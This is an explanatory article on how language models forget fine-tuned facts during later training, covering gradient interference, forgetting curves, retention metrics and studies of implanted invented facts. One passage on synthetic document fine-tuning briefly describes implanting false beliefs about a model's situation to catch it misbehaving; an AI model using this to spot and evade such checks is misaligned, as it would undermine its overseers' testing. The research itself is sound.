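# How language models forget fine-tuned facts during later, unrelated training

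## What happens to a taught fact when training goes on

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using a very long list of numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model make predictions on an enormous body of general text and correcting them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and developers use it to teach facts that the pretraining text lacked. Training usually continues after that. A developer who has taught a model the names of a company's products may then train it on conversations, code or mathematics that never mention them, and the model usually forgets some of the names. How much a model forgets varies enormously. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which models retained 92% of taught answers about obscure people and things after later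 training on mathematics problems, but fewer than 1% of random codes after later training on more random codes.

A model can be taught an invented fact, such as that the birthplace of Maren Oldquist is Tarvik. Before training, when given the words "The birthplace of Maren Oldquist is", the model spreads its probability over many place names and assigns almost none to Tarvik. The loss measures how wrong this prediction is. For a one-word answer, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct word, so it is about 4.6 when Tarvik has a probability of 1%, about 0.1 at 90%, and zero at 100%. A training step computes the loss on a handful of examples, then computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The step then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate is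 the multiplier that sets the size of the change. After enough steps, Tarvik becomes the most probable answer.

In the simplest sense, the weights hold a fact when their current values turn the prompt into the answer. A model that stops giving the answer may not have lost the fact, however. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes recall that collapsed and later came back, although the old facts never reappeared in training. Many of the weights that produce "Tarvik" also help produce other sentences, rather than forming a separate entry for Oldquist that later training could leave alone. A training step that improves those other sentences therefore changes the shared weights.

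### Teach A, train on B, test A

Researchers study this forgetting with a two-stage design, which Chen and colleagues set out formally. The first stage trains a pretrained model on set A, a collection of factoids, until the loss on A is close to zero and the model answers nearly every prompt correctly. A factoid is a single subject, relation and object, such as Oldquist, birthplace and Tarvik, written as a short prompt and answer. The second stage trains the same model on set B, which does not contain A's facts, until it has learned B as well. The experimenters then give the final model A's prompts and count the correct answers. For example, set A might contain the birthplaces of 2,000 invented people, and set B might contain several thousand school mathematics problems, which count as unrelated training because they neither repeat nor contradict the birthplaces. The test would then check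 whether the model still gives Tarvik as Oldquist's birthplace after learning the mathematics.

Chen and colleagues used sets of 2,000 factoids and dropped any that the model could already answer, because it might pass the final test on those from pretraining alone. Retention is the share of the first-stage gain in accuracy that remains after the later training. If a model answers 2% of the prompts about the first-stage facts before the first stage, 100% after it and 51% at the end, retention is (51 − 2) / (100 − 2), or one half.

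Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, used a stricter test. They taught models 320 associations, each linking an invented entity to one of four labels, using two phrasings for each. They then trained the models on 128 new associations of the same form and queried the old ones in a third phrasing kept out of training. A model that had only memorised a string of words would do badly on this test even before the later training.

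### From small networks to pretrained models

The same procedure was in use before language models existed. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the seventeen sums that involve adding one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) and then trained it on the seventeen sums that involve adding two. According to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who memorise a list of word pairs and then a competing list forget the first list gradually, and because of this contrast the network's forgetting was called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) also found that networks rapidly lost well-learned information when they learned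 new material. Both papers attribute the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise to inputs they have never seen.

Prior learning can reduce forgetting. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, reports that Phil Hetherington first trained a network on a large body of items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence. Interference then almost disappeared because the network's internal patterns for the new items overlapped less. Hetherington measured forgetting by how long the network took to relearn the old items, which is a more lenient test than checking whether it still gives the right answers.

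Thirty years later, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, ran the comparison on two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. Some copies of each model were pretrained and others started from random weights, with the same architecture, size and training schedule. The researchers took 23 kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as birthplace, manufacturer and native language, sampled 10,000 facts of each kind, and wrote every fact in five phrasings. They trained the models on one kind at a time, tested them on the earlier kinds after each, and repeated the whole cycle several times.

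The copies with random weights behaved like the networks of 1989. Their score on a kind of fact peaked just after they had learned it and often dropped to zero once they were trained on the next kind, and further cycles hardly helped. Even the scores that held up overstated what the copies remembered. They rose and fell with the similarity between the answers of the latest kind and those of the old one, with an average correlation above 0.9 for almost every kind. A model that has just learned people's native languages presumably gets some questions about official languages right because it now tends to answer with the name of a language.

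The pretrained copies also forgot at first, but they lost less with each cycle until they held all 23 kinds at once. Cao and colleagues then pretrained their own BERT model and tested it at intervals. By step 80,000 of 1.5 million, it had already changed from forgetting what it was taught to retaining it, and longer pretraining improved retention further.

This result is narrower than the common summary that pretrained models remember, because the models Cao and colleagues tested met every fact again in every cycle. In the two-stage design, the model sees set A only in the first stage. That resembles the first cycle, in which the pretrained copies also forgot. Cao and colleagues did not test models larger than BERT and GPT-2, although they expected the pattern to carry over. Chen and colleagues recorded losses in pretrained models with seven or eight billion weights, which fits the narrower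 reading.

### When a step on B harms A

Why should arithmetic disturb a birthplace at all? For a single training step, a short calculation gives the condition. Write **a** for the gradient of the loss on set A and **b** for the gradient of the loss on set B, both taken at the weights where the first stage ended, and η for the learning rate. A step on B changes the weights by −η**b**. For a small enough change, the loss on A shifts by its own gradient multiplied by that change, which gives

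change in loss on A ≈ −η (**a** · **b**)

The dot product **a** · **b** multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the minus signs cancel, and the step that lowers the loss on B raises the loss on A. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call this interference, and they call the opposite case, in which learning B also improves A, transfer. A gradient's dot product with itself is never negative, which is one reason replay, or mixing old examples into the later stage, reduces forgetting.

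Suppose a model has only two weights. The loss on the Oldquist fact is 0.5, so Tarvik has a probability of 61%. Let **a** = (2, −1) and η = 0.1. If **b** = (−1, 1), the step on B raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The first change adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the loss on A, and the second adds (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1. The loss goes from 0.5 to about 0.8, and the probability of Tarvik drops to 45%. Other gradients for B give other outcomes:

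| Gradient of B | **a** · **b** | Change in loss on A | Probability of Tarvik after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −3 | +0.3 | 45% |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −0.3 | 82% |

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the condition on five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the benchmark questions it had got wrong and measured how many of the others it forgot. Among the questions whose gradients opposed those of the training data, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the least. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the strongly opposed questions and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. Most of the other comparisons also showed a wide gap, but for the larger Llama model on medical questions it was negligible (12.6% against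 11.1%). The models could already answer these questions before the experiment, so the evidence for freshly taught factoids is indirect.

The same study broke the dot product down weight by weight, as in the example above. For the Qwen model on MMLU, about half of the weights helped A and contributed +710 to the total, while the other half contributed −1,242, so the helpful weights cancelled more than half of the harm. For the smaller Llama model on the same questions, about a third of the weights contributed +2,116 and the rest −64,263, so the helpful weights cancelled almost none of the harm.

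A single step is still a poor guide to a whole training run. The first problem is that the two-stage design trains A until its loss is almost zero. The slope of the loss is nearly flat there, so **a** is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no forgetting, whatever B contains. The forgetting comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula leaves out. Suppose that the loss on the Oldquist fact now starts at zero and grows as twice the square of the distance that the first weight has moved, while the second weight has no effect. One step of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.02 and leaves the probability of Tarvik at 98%. Ten such steps in the same direction raise the loss to 2, a hundred times as much, and the probability falls to 14%. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that this square law is exact for a simplified learner with fixed internal features and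 a squared-error loss. It also proves that such a learner can learn B without any forgetting if a solution for B lies along directions that don't affect the loss on A, like the second weight here. The internal features of language models change during training, so the theorem is a guide to how they forget but doesn't apply to them directly.

Su and Zhang tested how well local reasoning predicts forgetting in practice. For each old fact, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. They used the margin because a model keeps giving the right answer until a rival becomes more probable, however much the loss has risen. They nudged the weights slightly during training on B and fitted a linear model of how the margins responded. It predicted the effect of new nudges almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but the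 five preregistered forecasts of forgetting that they based on it all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the linear model. The gradient condition can therefore help rank facts by their risk of being forgotten, as Yang and colleagues used it, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular fact will survive a training run.

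The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) states the condition for any update direction **u**, replacing **a** · **b** with **a** · **u**, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, rescales the step for each weight separately, so **u** and **b** can point in quite different directions. Su and Zhang found that the margins responded in proportion to a nudge throughout a run with plain gradient descent, but for only about ten steps with Adam.

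### Beliefs taught through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches a claim through documents rather than prompts and answers. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that presuppose the claim, and the target model trains on them as if they were more pretraining text. Researchers usually choose a false claim so they can tell that the model learned it from these documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. Its standard recipe mixes 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trains Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. One implanted claim is that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, although real recipes call for 350 °F. The trained models generally applied the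 implanted claims in tasks that did not mention them, and mostly kept to them when told that their fine-tuning had included something false. Claims that contradict basic science held up less well.

People who use the method need to know how long an implanted belief lasts, because the model often has more training ahead of it. Some researchers implant false information about a dangerous subject to displace what the model knew, and the true information may resurface if later training weakens the false version. Others implant a belief about the model's situation to catch misbehaviour, which no longer works once the belief is gone. Developers also use the technique to shape a model's character, with claims they believe are true. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents about its intended values before the fine-tuning that teaches it to act on them.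 In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a similar stage in the training of Anthropic's Claude models, followed by chat fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for better attempts. They found that the benefit of the documents outlasted reinforcement learning in a small Claude model. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the result is weaker evidence about later training on unrelated material.

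## Measuring retention and reading the forgetting curve

A forgetting curve plots retention of a fact against the number of later training steps or tokens. It shows how quickly the model is losing the fact, which a single test at the end of training can't show. Two early studies of these curves in language models suggest different outcomes. In one, retention falls on a trend that would reach zero, while in the other it levels off. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

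### Running the test

The test should leave out anything the model already knew. Invented facts make this easier, but a model can still guess some of them. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented events and questions about them. They then asked GPT-4o each question twice, once with the document and once without. Their multiple-choice tests used only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

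Researchers who use real documents need to search the training data for overlapping text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents into the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion weights. Beforehand, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of its training data for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in the candidate documents, and threw out 156 candidates.

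The level after the first stage is the starting point of the curve, so an error there distorts every later value. The timing of this measurement matters because the probability of a fact can keep rising for a while after the model has trained on it. This happens because most optimisers use momentum, which makes each step also repeat a fading share of earlier steps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took the highest value within 50 steps as the starting level. If the test comes too late, some forgetting has already happened, so the recorded peak is too low and retention looks better than it is. Banaei and colleagues had a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so their first reading came 495 steps late on average, and they treat their retention figures as upper bounds.

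Their experiment also shows why a curve needs many checkpoints. They inserted documents throughout a training stage of 23,852 steps and measured each one's effect on the model as the increase in the probability of its text. By the end, documents from the first 4,000 steps had kept at most 21% of their peak effect. They still had about as much effect as documents from late in the stage, but only because the learning rate was higher early on, which had made their peak about four times as high. Measurements taken only at the end would have suggested that the model had forgotten nothing.

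Tests should also be more frequent early in the new training. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, learned a series of tasks, its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster in the first steps of new training than later on. Tests after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps would capture this early rise, while tests every 1,000 steps would miss most of it.

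The wording of the questions also affects measured retention. Chang and colleagues wrote three kinds of question for each invented passage. The first repeats a sentence from the passage and leaves out its last phrase. The second paraphrases that sentence and asks for the same phrase. The third requires the model to combine several statements, for example to name the pact that came out of a Martian government's diplomacy with Jupiter's moons. Changing the form of the text between training and testing can also make a large difference. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of scientific papers and tested on text extracted from the PDFs, the mismatch reduced the measured effect to about a third.

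### Why the test needs a control model

A control model goes through the same later training but never learns the taught facts. Without one, general improvement can be mistaken for memory. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of their invented events, then tested it on all of them. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose almost as much on the events left out of training as on those included. Training on ordinary web text alone produced no such rise. The model had probably learned patterns common to GPT-4o's fictions, as well as any particular facts, although documents about different events may also have overlapped.

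Banaei and colleagues could measure this effect closely because the Allen Institute for AI had released a model trained with the same random seed and the same data in the same order, except for the replaced portions. They also arranged their documents in 7,814 matched pairs and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on still became more probable in the model with the insertions, by 0.042 per token in log probability. Training on a paper itself added only 0.023. Comparing the two models without the held-out papers would therefore have overestimated the effect of memory by a factor of nearly three.

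The same problem can arise during the later stage. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, point out that scores on old tasks mix forgetting with any improvement that the new data bring. A correction is to subtract the control's score at the same checkpoint:

retention = (taught score − control score now) / (taught score − control score after the first stage)

Suppose the taught model answers 100% of the birthplace questions correctly after the first stage and 40% at the end, while the control goes from 2% to 20% because the later data taught both models to answer with common place names. Comparing the taught model with its own score before training gives a retention of (40 − 2) / (100 − 2), or 39%. Subtracting the control's score at each stage instead gives (40 − 20) / (100 − 2), or 20%. This removes the most obvious error, which is counting the gain from better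 guessing as retention, but it is only an approximation because a guess and a remembered fact can produce the same correct answer.

### Accuracy, log probability and judged answers

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers with exactly the expected words. It is easy to interpret and hard to dispute, but it counts "a town called Tarvik" as wrong if the expected answer is "Tarvik". It also stays the same when the probability of "Tarvik" falls from 99% to 40%, as long as every other answer stays below 40%. A small further drop can then change the model's answer from correct to wrong.

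The log probability of the correct answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed, follows the whole decline. It can also make a useless memory look healthy. Suppose the log probability of Tarvik is −8 before the first stage, −0.01 after it and −2 at the end of later training, when the model gives some other town a probability of 20%. The model then has three quite different values of retention:

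| Measure | Before | After the first stage | At the end | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −8 | −0.01 | −2 | 75% |
| Probability | 0.03% | 99% | 14% | 14% |
| Exact match | wrong | right | wrong | 0% |

Each of these is valid for a different purpose. Accuracy is the right measure for a product that must answer correctly, because a user who asks for the birthplace gets the wrong town. A researcher who wants to know whether the weights still favour Tarvik more than they did at first needs the log probability.

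Judged answers suit facts that have no single short form, such as an implanted belief. The model answers an open question, and a person or another language model decides whether the answer agrees with the fact. This allows for rewording and can cover tasks where the model has to use the fact without being asked about it directly. But the judge also makes errors, and those errors may change along the curve. For example, later chat training may make the model's answers longer and more cautious, and if the judge marks caution as disagreement, this change in style will look like forgetting. It therefore makes sense to keep the judge and its instructions fixed, check a sample by hand, and have the judge mark the control model's answers too.

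Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to vet their multi-step questions, but the instructions they gave it contain a mistake. One worked example describes a question as properly designed and then gives the verdict "no", although a good question should get a "yes". They don't report whether this affected which questions they selected.

A model can lose the ability to produce something long before it loses the ability to understand it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the dropped rules. But when a sequence already contained those rules, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next for orders of magnitude more training steps. The later data were not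 strictly unrelated, because they taught the models which rules to avoid. Still, the experiment suggests that a forgetting curve based only on what a model produces can understate what it retains.

### Reducing a curve to one number

*ForgetBench* (2026), a benchmark for facts that researchers insert by editing a model, defines several summaries of a forgetting curve. The half-life is the number of later edits after which accuracy has dropped to half its initial level. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole record, so it depends on the record's length. Decay averages the drops in accuracy between neighbouring points. If this is a plain average over a whole curve, the intermediate accuracies cancel and leave only the first and last, so a sudden collapse and a slow decline can get the same score.

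A better-known summary puts forgetting and learning into one ratio. It comes from Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, who trained the language model T5 further on recent news. They used three sets of fill-in-the-blank sentences. InvariantLAMA covers facts from the original pretraining that should not change, such as Dante's birthplace. UpdatedLAMA covers facts that the news had made out of date, and NewLAMA covers facts that appeared only in the news. For one round of further training, the forgotten-to-gained ratio, or FUAR, is

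FUAR = loss on InvariantLAMA / (gain on UpdatedLAMA + gain on NewLAMA)

Any negative loss or gain counts as zero. If the model loses 6 points on the first set and gains 2 and 4 on the others, the ratio is 6 / (2 + 4) = 1. A ratio of zero means no forgetting. If the model gains nothing, the result is "no gain", which is the worst case.

Jang and colleagues describe the ratio as the number of old facts lost for each fact gained. If the scores are percentages, this is only roughly true, because the sets differ in size. One point would be about 175 facts on InvariantLAMA but only eight or nine on either of the other sets.

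More importantly for fine-tuned facts, the benchmark's numerator measures the loss of older knowledge from pretraining, so a model could forget every fact a developer taught it and still have a FUAR of zero. However, the general formula allows a forgetting test for each earlier corpus in a series, so a developer could include a test of the taught facts.

### A straight line in log time

Chang and colleagues made the most detailed record of how models forget newly learned facts, although they studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented people, places and events, with 15 questions for each. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The models trained on 40 of the passages once, on another 40 ten times in identical form, and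 on the remaining 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with repetitions 100 steps apart. About 1,500 steps of ordinary pretraining followed.

The researchers used two measures, both based on the log probability of the missing phrase. Effectivity is the rise from just before an exposure to the peak soon after it. Retainability is the share of the total rise that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

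retainability = (log probability now − log probability before any exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before any exposure)

If the value is −8 before exposure, −3 at the peak and −6 later, it rose by 5 and 2 of that gain remains, so the retainability is 2/5, or 40%. Each exposure raised the value immediately, but part of the gain faded before the next exposure. The model learned a passage only because the gains built up faster than they faded.

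When Chang and colleagues plotted average retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points lay close to a straight line. The decay constant is the steepness of that line. For the 7-billion model it ranged from 0.14 to 0.26:

| Passages | Question | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | Training wording | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
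| Duplicated | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Duplicated | Multi-step | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | Training wording | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Multi-step | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

They fitted a logarithmic formula, although they call it a power law. Each tenfold increase in steps subtracts the same amount from retention, so the fitted line reaches zero at a definite step. Under a power law, each tenfold increase would multiply retention by the same factor, and retention would never reach zero.

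The main text doesn't give the base of the logarithm, which is needed to use the constants, but it can be worked out from the appendix. For duplicated passages in the training wording, at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the line reaches zero at a log token count of 11.02. Each step covered 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.19 million tokens. Base 10 gives a plausible 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps, whereas natural logarithms would give about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single step. The constant of 0.25 must use base 10 too, because with natural logarithms the line would put retention after 100 steps at 138%.

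After *t* steps, then, retention for these passages is about 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / *t*). After 100 steps the ratio is 250, its logarithm is 2.4, and about 60% of the gain remains. After 1,000 steps it is 35%. After 10,000 it would be 10%, but the record stops near 1,500, so that figure is an extrapolation. The same calculation for other passages and questions at this checkpoint gives:

| Passages | Question | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps (extrapolated) | Line reaches zero near |
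|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | Training wording | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25,000 steps |
| Paraphrased | Training wording | 58% | 37% | 16% | 56,000 steps |
| Duplicated | Paraphrase | 59% | 34% | 9% | 23,000 steps |
| Paraphrased | Paraphrase | 53% | 30% | 7% | 21,000 steps |

For duplicated passages tested in their training wording, half the gain is gone by about step 250. Exponential decay with that half-life would leave about 6% of the gain after 1,000 steps, but the line gives 35%.

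Chang and colleagues conclude that the model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than duplicated ones. The decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model support this in seven of nine comparisons, with one tie and one reversal. But the practical difference over the recorded period is small. Based on the published slopes and zero points, retention after 1,000 steps is between 30% and 44% in all eighteen cases, and it is sometimes lower for paraphrased passages. Duplication also produced larger gains initially, and the two groups had reached similar levels by the end of the record.

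The advantage also did not appear everywhere. In the 1-billion model at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the constants for paraphrased passages were higher on two kinds of question and equal on the third. In the 7-billion model, smaller batches mostly removed the difference. This evidence alone is not enough to count on paraphrasing to slow forgetting, though paraphrasing may well help a model answer questions in new wording.

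Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that the gradients of duplicated sequences conflicted with other influences in training, and that this conflict caused forgetting. Duplicated passages might fade faster than paraphrases for the same reason, although that study compared them with rare sequences. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), however, found in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that models took longer to forget examples they had seen more often. This is compatible with the result from Chang and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Jagielski and colleagues compared many repetitions with few, and measured how long an example stayed detectable. Chang and colleagues kept the number of exposures at ten, varied the wording, and measured the share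 of the gain that remained.

### The forgetting baseline

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found a forgetting curve that seemed to stop falling. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Partway through, they trained a model once on a set of held-back articles, then returned to the usual training set. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding text. The share of memorised tokens in the held-back articles fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly. It changed by about one percentage point per pass in the first three passes through the training set, and by no more than about a tenth of that in the last three.

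They called the lowest value on such a curve the forgetting baseline. The baseline rose steadily with model size. In the smallest model, it rose by around a percentage point when they repeated the special articles several times in a row, but hardly changed when they spaced the repetitions out. The baseline was also almost the same whether the model saw the articles on the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass.

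However, the baseline includes general skill at predicting text, so it doesn't measure how much the model remembered of the special articles. Any competent language model predicts many words correctly in a Wikipedia article it has never seen, and a larger model usually predicts more. Tirumala and colleagues did not subtract the score of a model that had skipped the special articles, so an unknown part of the baseline, and of its increase with model size, comes from this general skill. The later training was on more Wikipedia articles, which would help to maintain the skill.

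The choice of measure matters too. In Tirumala and colleagues' experiment, accuracy levelled off while perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) kept getting worse on the same articles. The model was assigning less and less probability to words that it still predicted correctly. Chang and colleagues measured log probability, which determines perplexity, and they found no floor either.

A shrinking learning rate can also flatten a forgetting curve. In these runs, the rate was scheduled to reach zero after 100 billion tokens, or about 970 passes through the data. It had probably fallen by only a few percent by the 63rd pass, so this decay is unlikely to explain much of the levelling-off unless the runs continued for hundreds of passes.

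### Zero or a floor?

Over a short record, a line that ends at zero and a curve that ends at a floor can look almost the same. Take Chang and colleagues' line for duplicated passages and compare it with an invented curve that has a floor of 20%:

retention = 0.20 + 0.80 / (1 + (*t* / 100)^0.6)

| Steps after the last exposure | Line to zero | Curve with a 20% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 84% |
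| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 36% |
| 1,500 | 31% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 23% |

Between 10 and 1,500 steps, the two curves are never more than three percentage points apart. A gap this small could easily go unnoticed, since the lines that Chang and colleagues fitted left up to a fifth of the variation unexplained for the training wording and paraphrases, and more for multi-step questions. By 10,000 steps, retention on one curve is two and a half times that on the other. The fast-then-slow pattern in *FOREVER* is consistent with both curves, so it can't be used to choose between them.

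The longer record from Banaei and colleagues comes closer to testing the shape of the curve. On average, documents kept 68% of their peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. If each figure is placed at the middle of its range, a straight line in log time passes within two points of all three and reaches zero near 32,000 steps. An exponential decay towards a floor of about 16% fits equally well. A plain exponential does not, because the proportional rate of forgetting halved between the first interval and the second. The record is too short to distinguish the straight line from the decay towards a floor, and the learning rate fell to zero over the stage, which would slow forgetting whatever the shape of the curve. The study also measured the probability of whole documents that the model had usually seen once, rather than its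 answers to questions about a fact.

Jagielski and colleagues observed complete forgetting when they inserted strings of random tokens into the training of a 110-million-parameter language model, between one and 100 times each. They scored each string by how its loss ranked among the possible alternatives, on a scale where random guessing gets 1. The strings scored about 2 at first and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. However, the model's memory of the strings was weak to begin with, and later training would not have reinforced it because random strings have little in common with the text that followed. Facts about people and places might behave differently, and retention of fabricated facts can plateau at its own level.

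Repeating a passage many times does not prevent the decline. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models built to study memorisation. Their performance on passages inserted 256 times peaked once they had been trained on the last copies, and then decayed.

A plateau can also be temporary. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the models' ability to interpret the dropped rules stayed nearly constant for a long time before it began to decline. If measurement had stopped during that period, the curve would have appeared to have a floor close to 100%. Recall also sometimes collapses and then returns, a pattern that neither a line falling to zero nor a curve with a floor can describe.

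It makes sense to fit several curves to the same retention measurements. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) fits an exponential, an exponential with a floor, and a power law to data from image classifiers. It excludes examples the classifier never forgot. A flat line fits those examples perfectly, so including them would make any formula seem to describe forgetting better than it does. For a language model, one could fit each curve to the earlier measurements and see which best predicts the later ones.

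All of this evidence on factual recall comes from pretraining or something close to it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 steps covered more than four billion tokens of varied text, and the models saw each passage at most ten times. Fine-tuning typically repeats a small set of facts until the loss is close to zero, then continues with much smaller batches of narrower data. Batch size and learning rate both affect the speed of forgetting, so the figures of 60%, 35% and 10% can't be used to predict when a model will forget a fine-tuned fact. A developer who has 1,500 steps of measurements and needs a forecast for step 10,000 should calculate it with both a line that falls to zero and a curve that levels off above zero, and plan for the lower result until later tests rule it out.

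## Teaching a fact so that it lasts

Developers who fine-tune a model often can't control its later training, but they can choose which facts to teach, how many times to present each one, how far apart to space the presentations and how much to vary the wording. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested several of these choices in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, and some of their invented facts survived 10,000 steps of unrelated training.

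### Five absurd facts

The researchers wrote five short passages that contradict common knowledge and called the set Outlandish. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet that killed the dinosaurs. In another, clouds are sheep that graze the sky. Each passage has two sentences and four or five unexpected keywords, such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet". Google's Gemini model wrote 20 versions of each sentence. The researchers then paired versions of the first sentence with versions of the second to get at least 200 phrasings of each passage.

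They taught these facts one at a time to PaLM-8B, a Google model with eight billion weights, while it trained on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. Each training step used only two examples, and the researchers presented the fact by replacing one of them with a phrasing of the passage. To test recall, they gave the model the passage up to a keyword and checked whether it predicted that keyword. They also recorded the perplexity of the keywords. Before the first stage, the model predicted none of the keywords.

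The model forgot rapidly just after the last presentation, and then the forgetting seemed to level off. After 10,000 further steps, it still predicted some of the keywords, whether it had trained on 10, 50 or 200 presentations. The results Sun and colleagues describe cover about 10,000 steps after the last presentation, although they write "tens of thousands" in their abstract. They also saw long-lasting memories in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion weights, in Gemma-2B, and with two other fine-tuning datasets.

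In a separate experiment, the presentations continued at regular intervals. One presentation every 1,200 batches was enough for perfect recall of the keywords. Perplexity fell at each presentation, and the improvement carried over to the next. At that rate, the fact appears only eight times in 10,000 steps, or in one training example out of 2,400.

The learning rate was constant, so a shrinking rate can't explain the plateau. But accuracy on each passage is measured with only five keywords, so it can only change in jumps of 20 percentage points, which can hide a slow decline. A decline that is linear in the logarithm of training time would also look nearly flat after the first few thousand steps, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy would never fall further.

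With only two examples per step, the 10,000 steps of later training also covered just 20,000 short examples, about as many sequences as ten steps of the pretraining that Chang and colleagues studied. Sun and colleagues tried batches of up to 32 on a smaller PaLM model, but used a batch of two for most experiments.

### Conflicting, ordinary and scrambled facts

Sun and colleagues' central finding is that the model forgot absurd passages much more slowly than ordinary or scrambled ones. For each absurd passage, they wrote an ordinary one with the same keywords in sensible places, such as a passage about a spaceship to Uranus with a single toilet. The scrambled version kept the opening words of the absurd passage and shuffled the rest.

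Surprise alone can't explain this, because the scrambled text was at least as hard to predict. The absurd passages combined surprising words with normal grammar and a coherent subject, and perhaps both are necessary for a memory to last. But with only five sets of passages, the difference could also come from some other feature of the texts. At least one of the ordinary passages also contains an absurd phrase, in which sponges contribute to "the health of the marine multiverse". Errors like this would probably make the difference between ordinary and absurd passages look smaller than it is.

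A model can quickly forget a fact even if it contradicts common knowledge. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, most of which contradicted what it had already learned. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen by the end of training. This doesn't refute the ranking that Sun and colleagues found, because the study did not include ordinary facts for comparison and its later training consisted of more invented facts, which is a harsher test than Alpaca.

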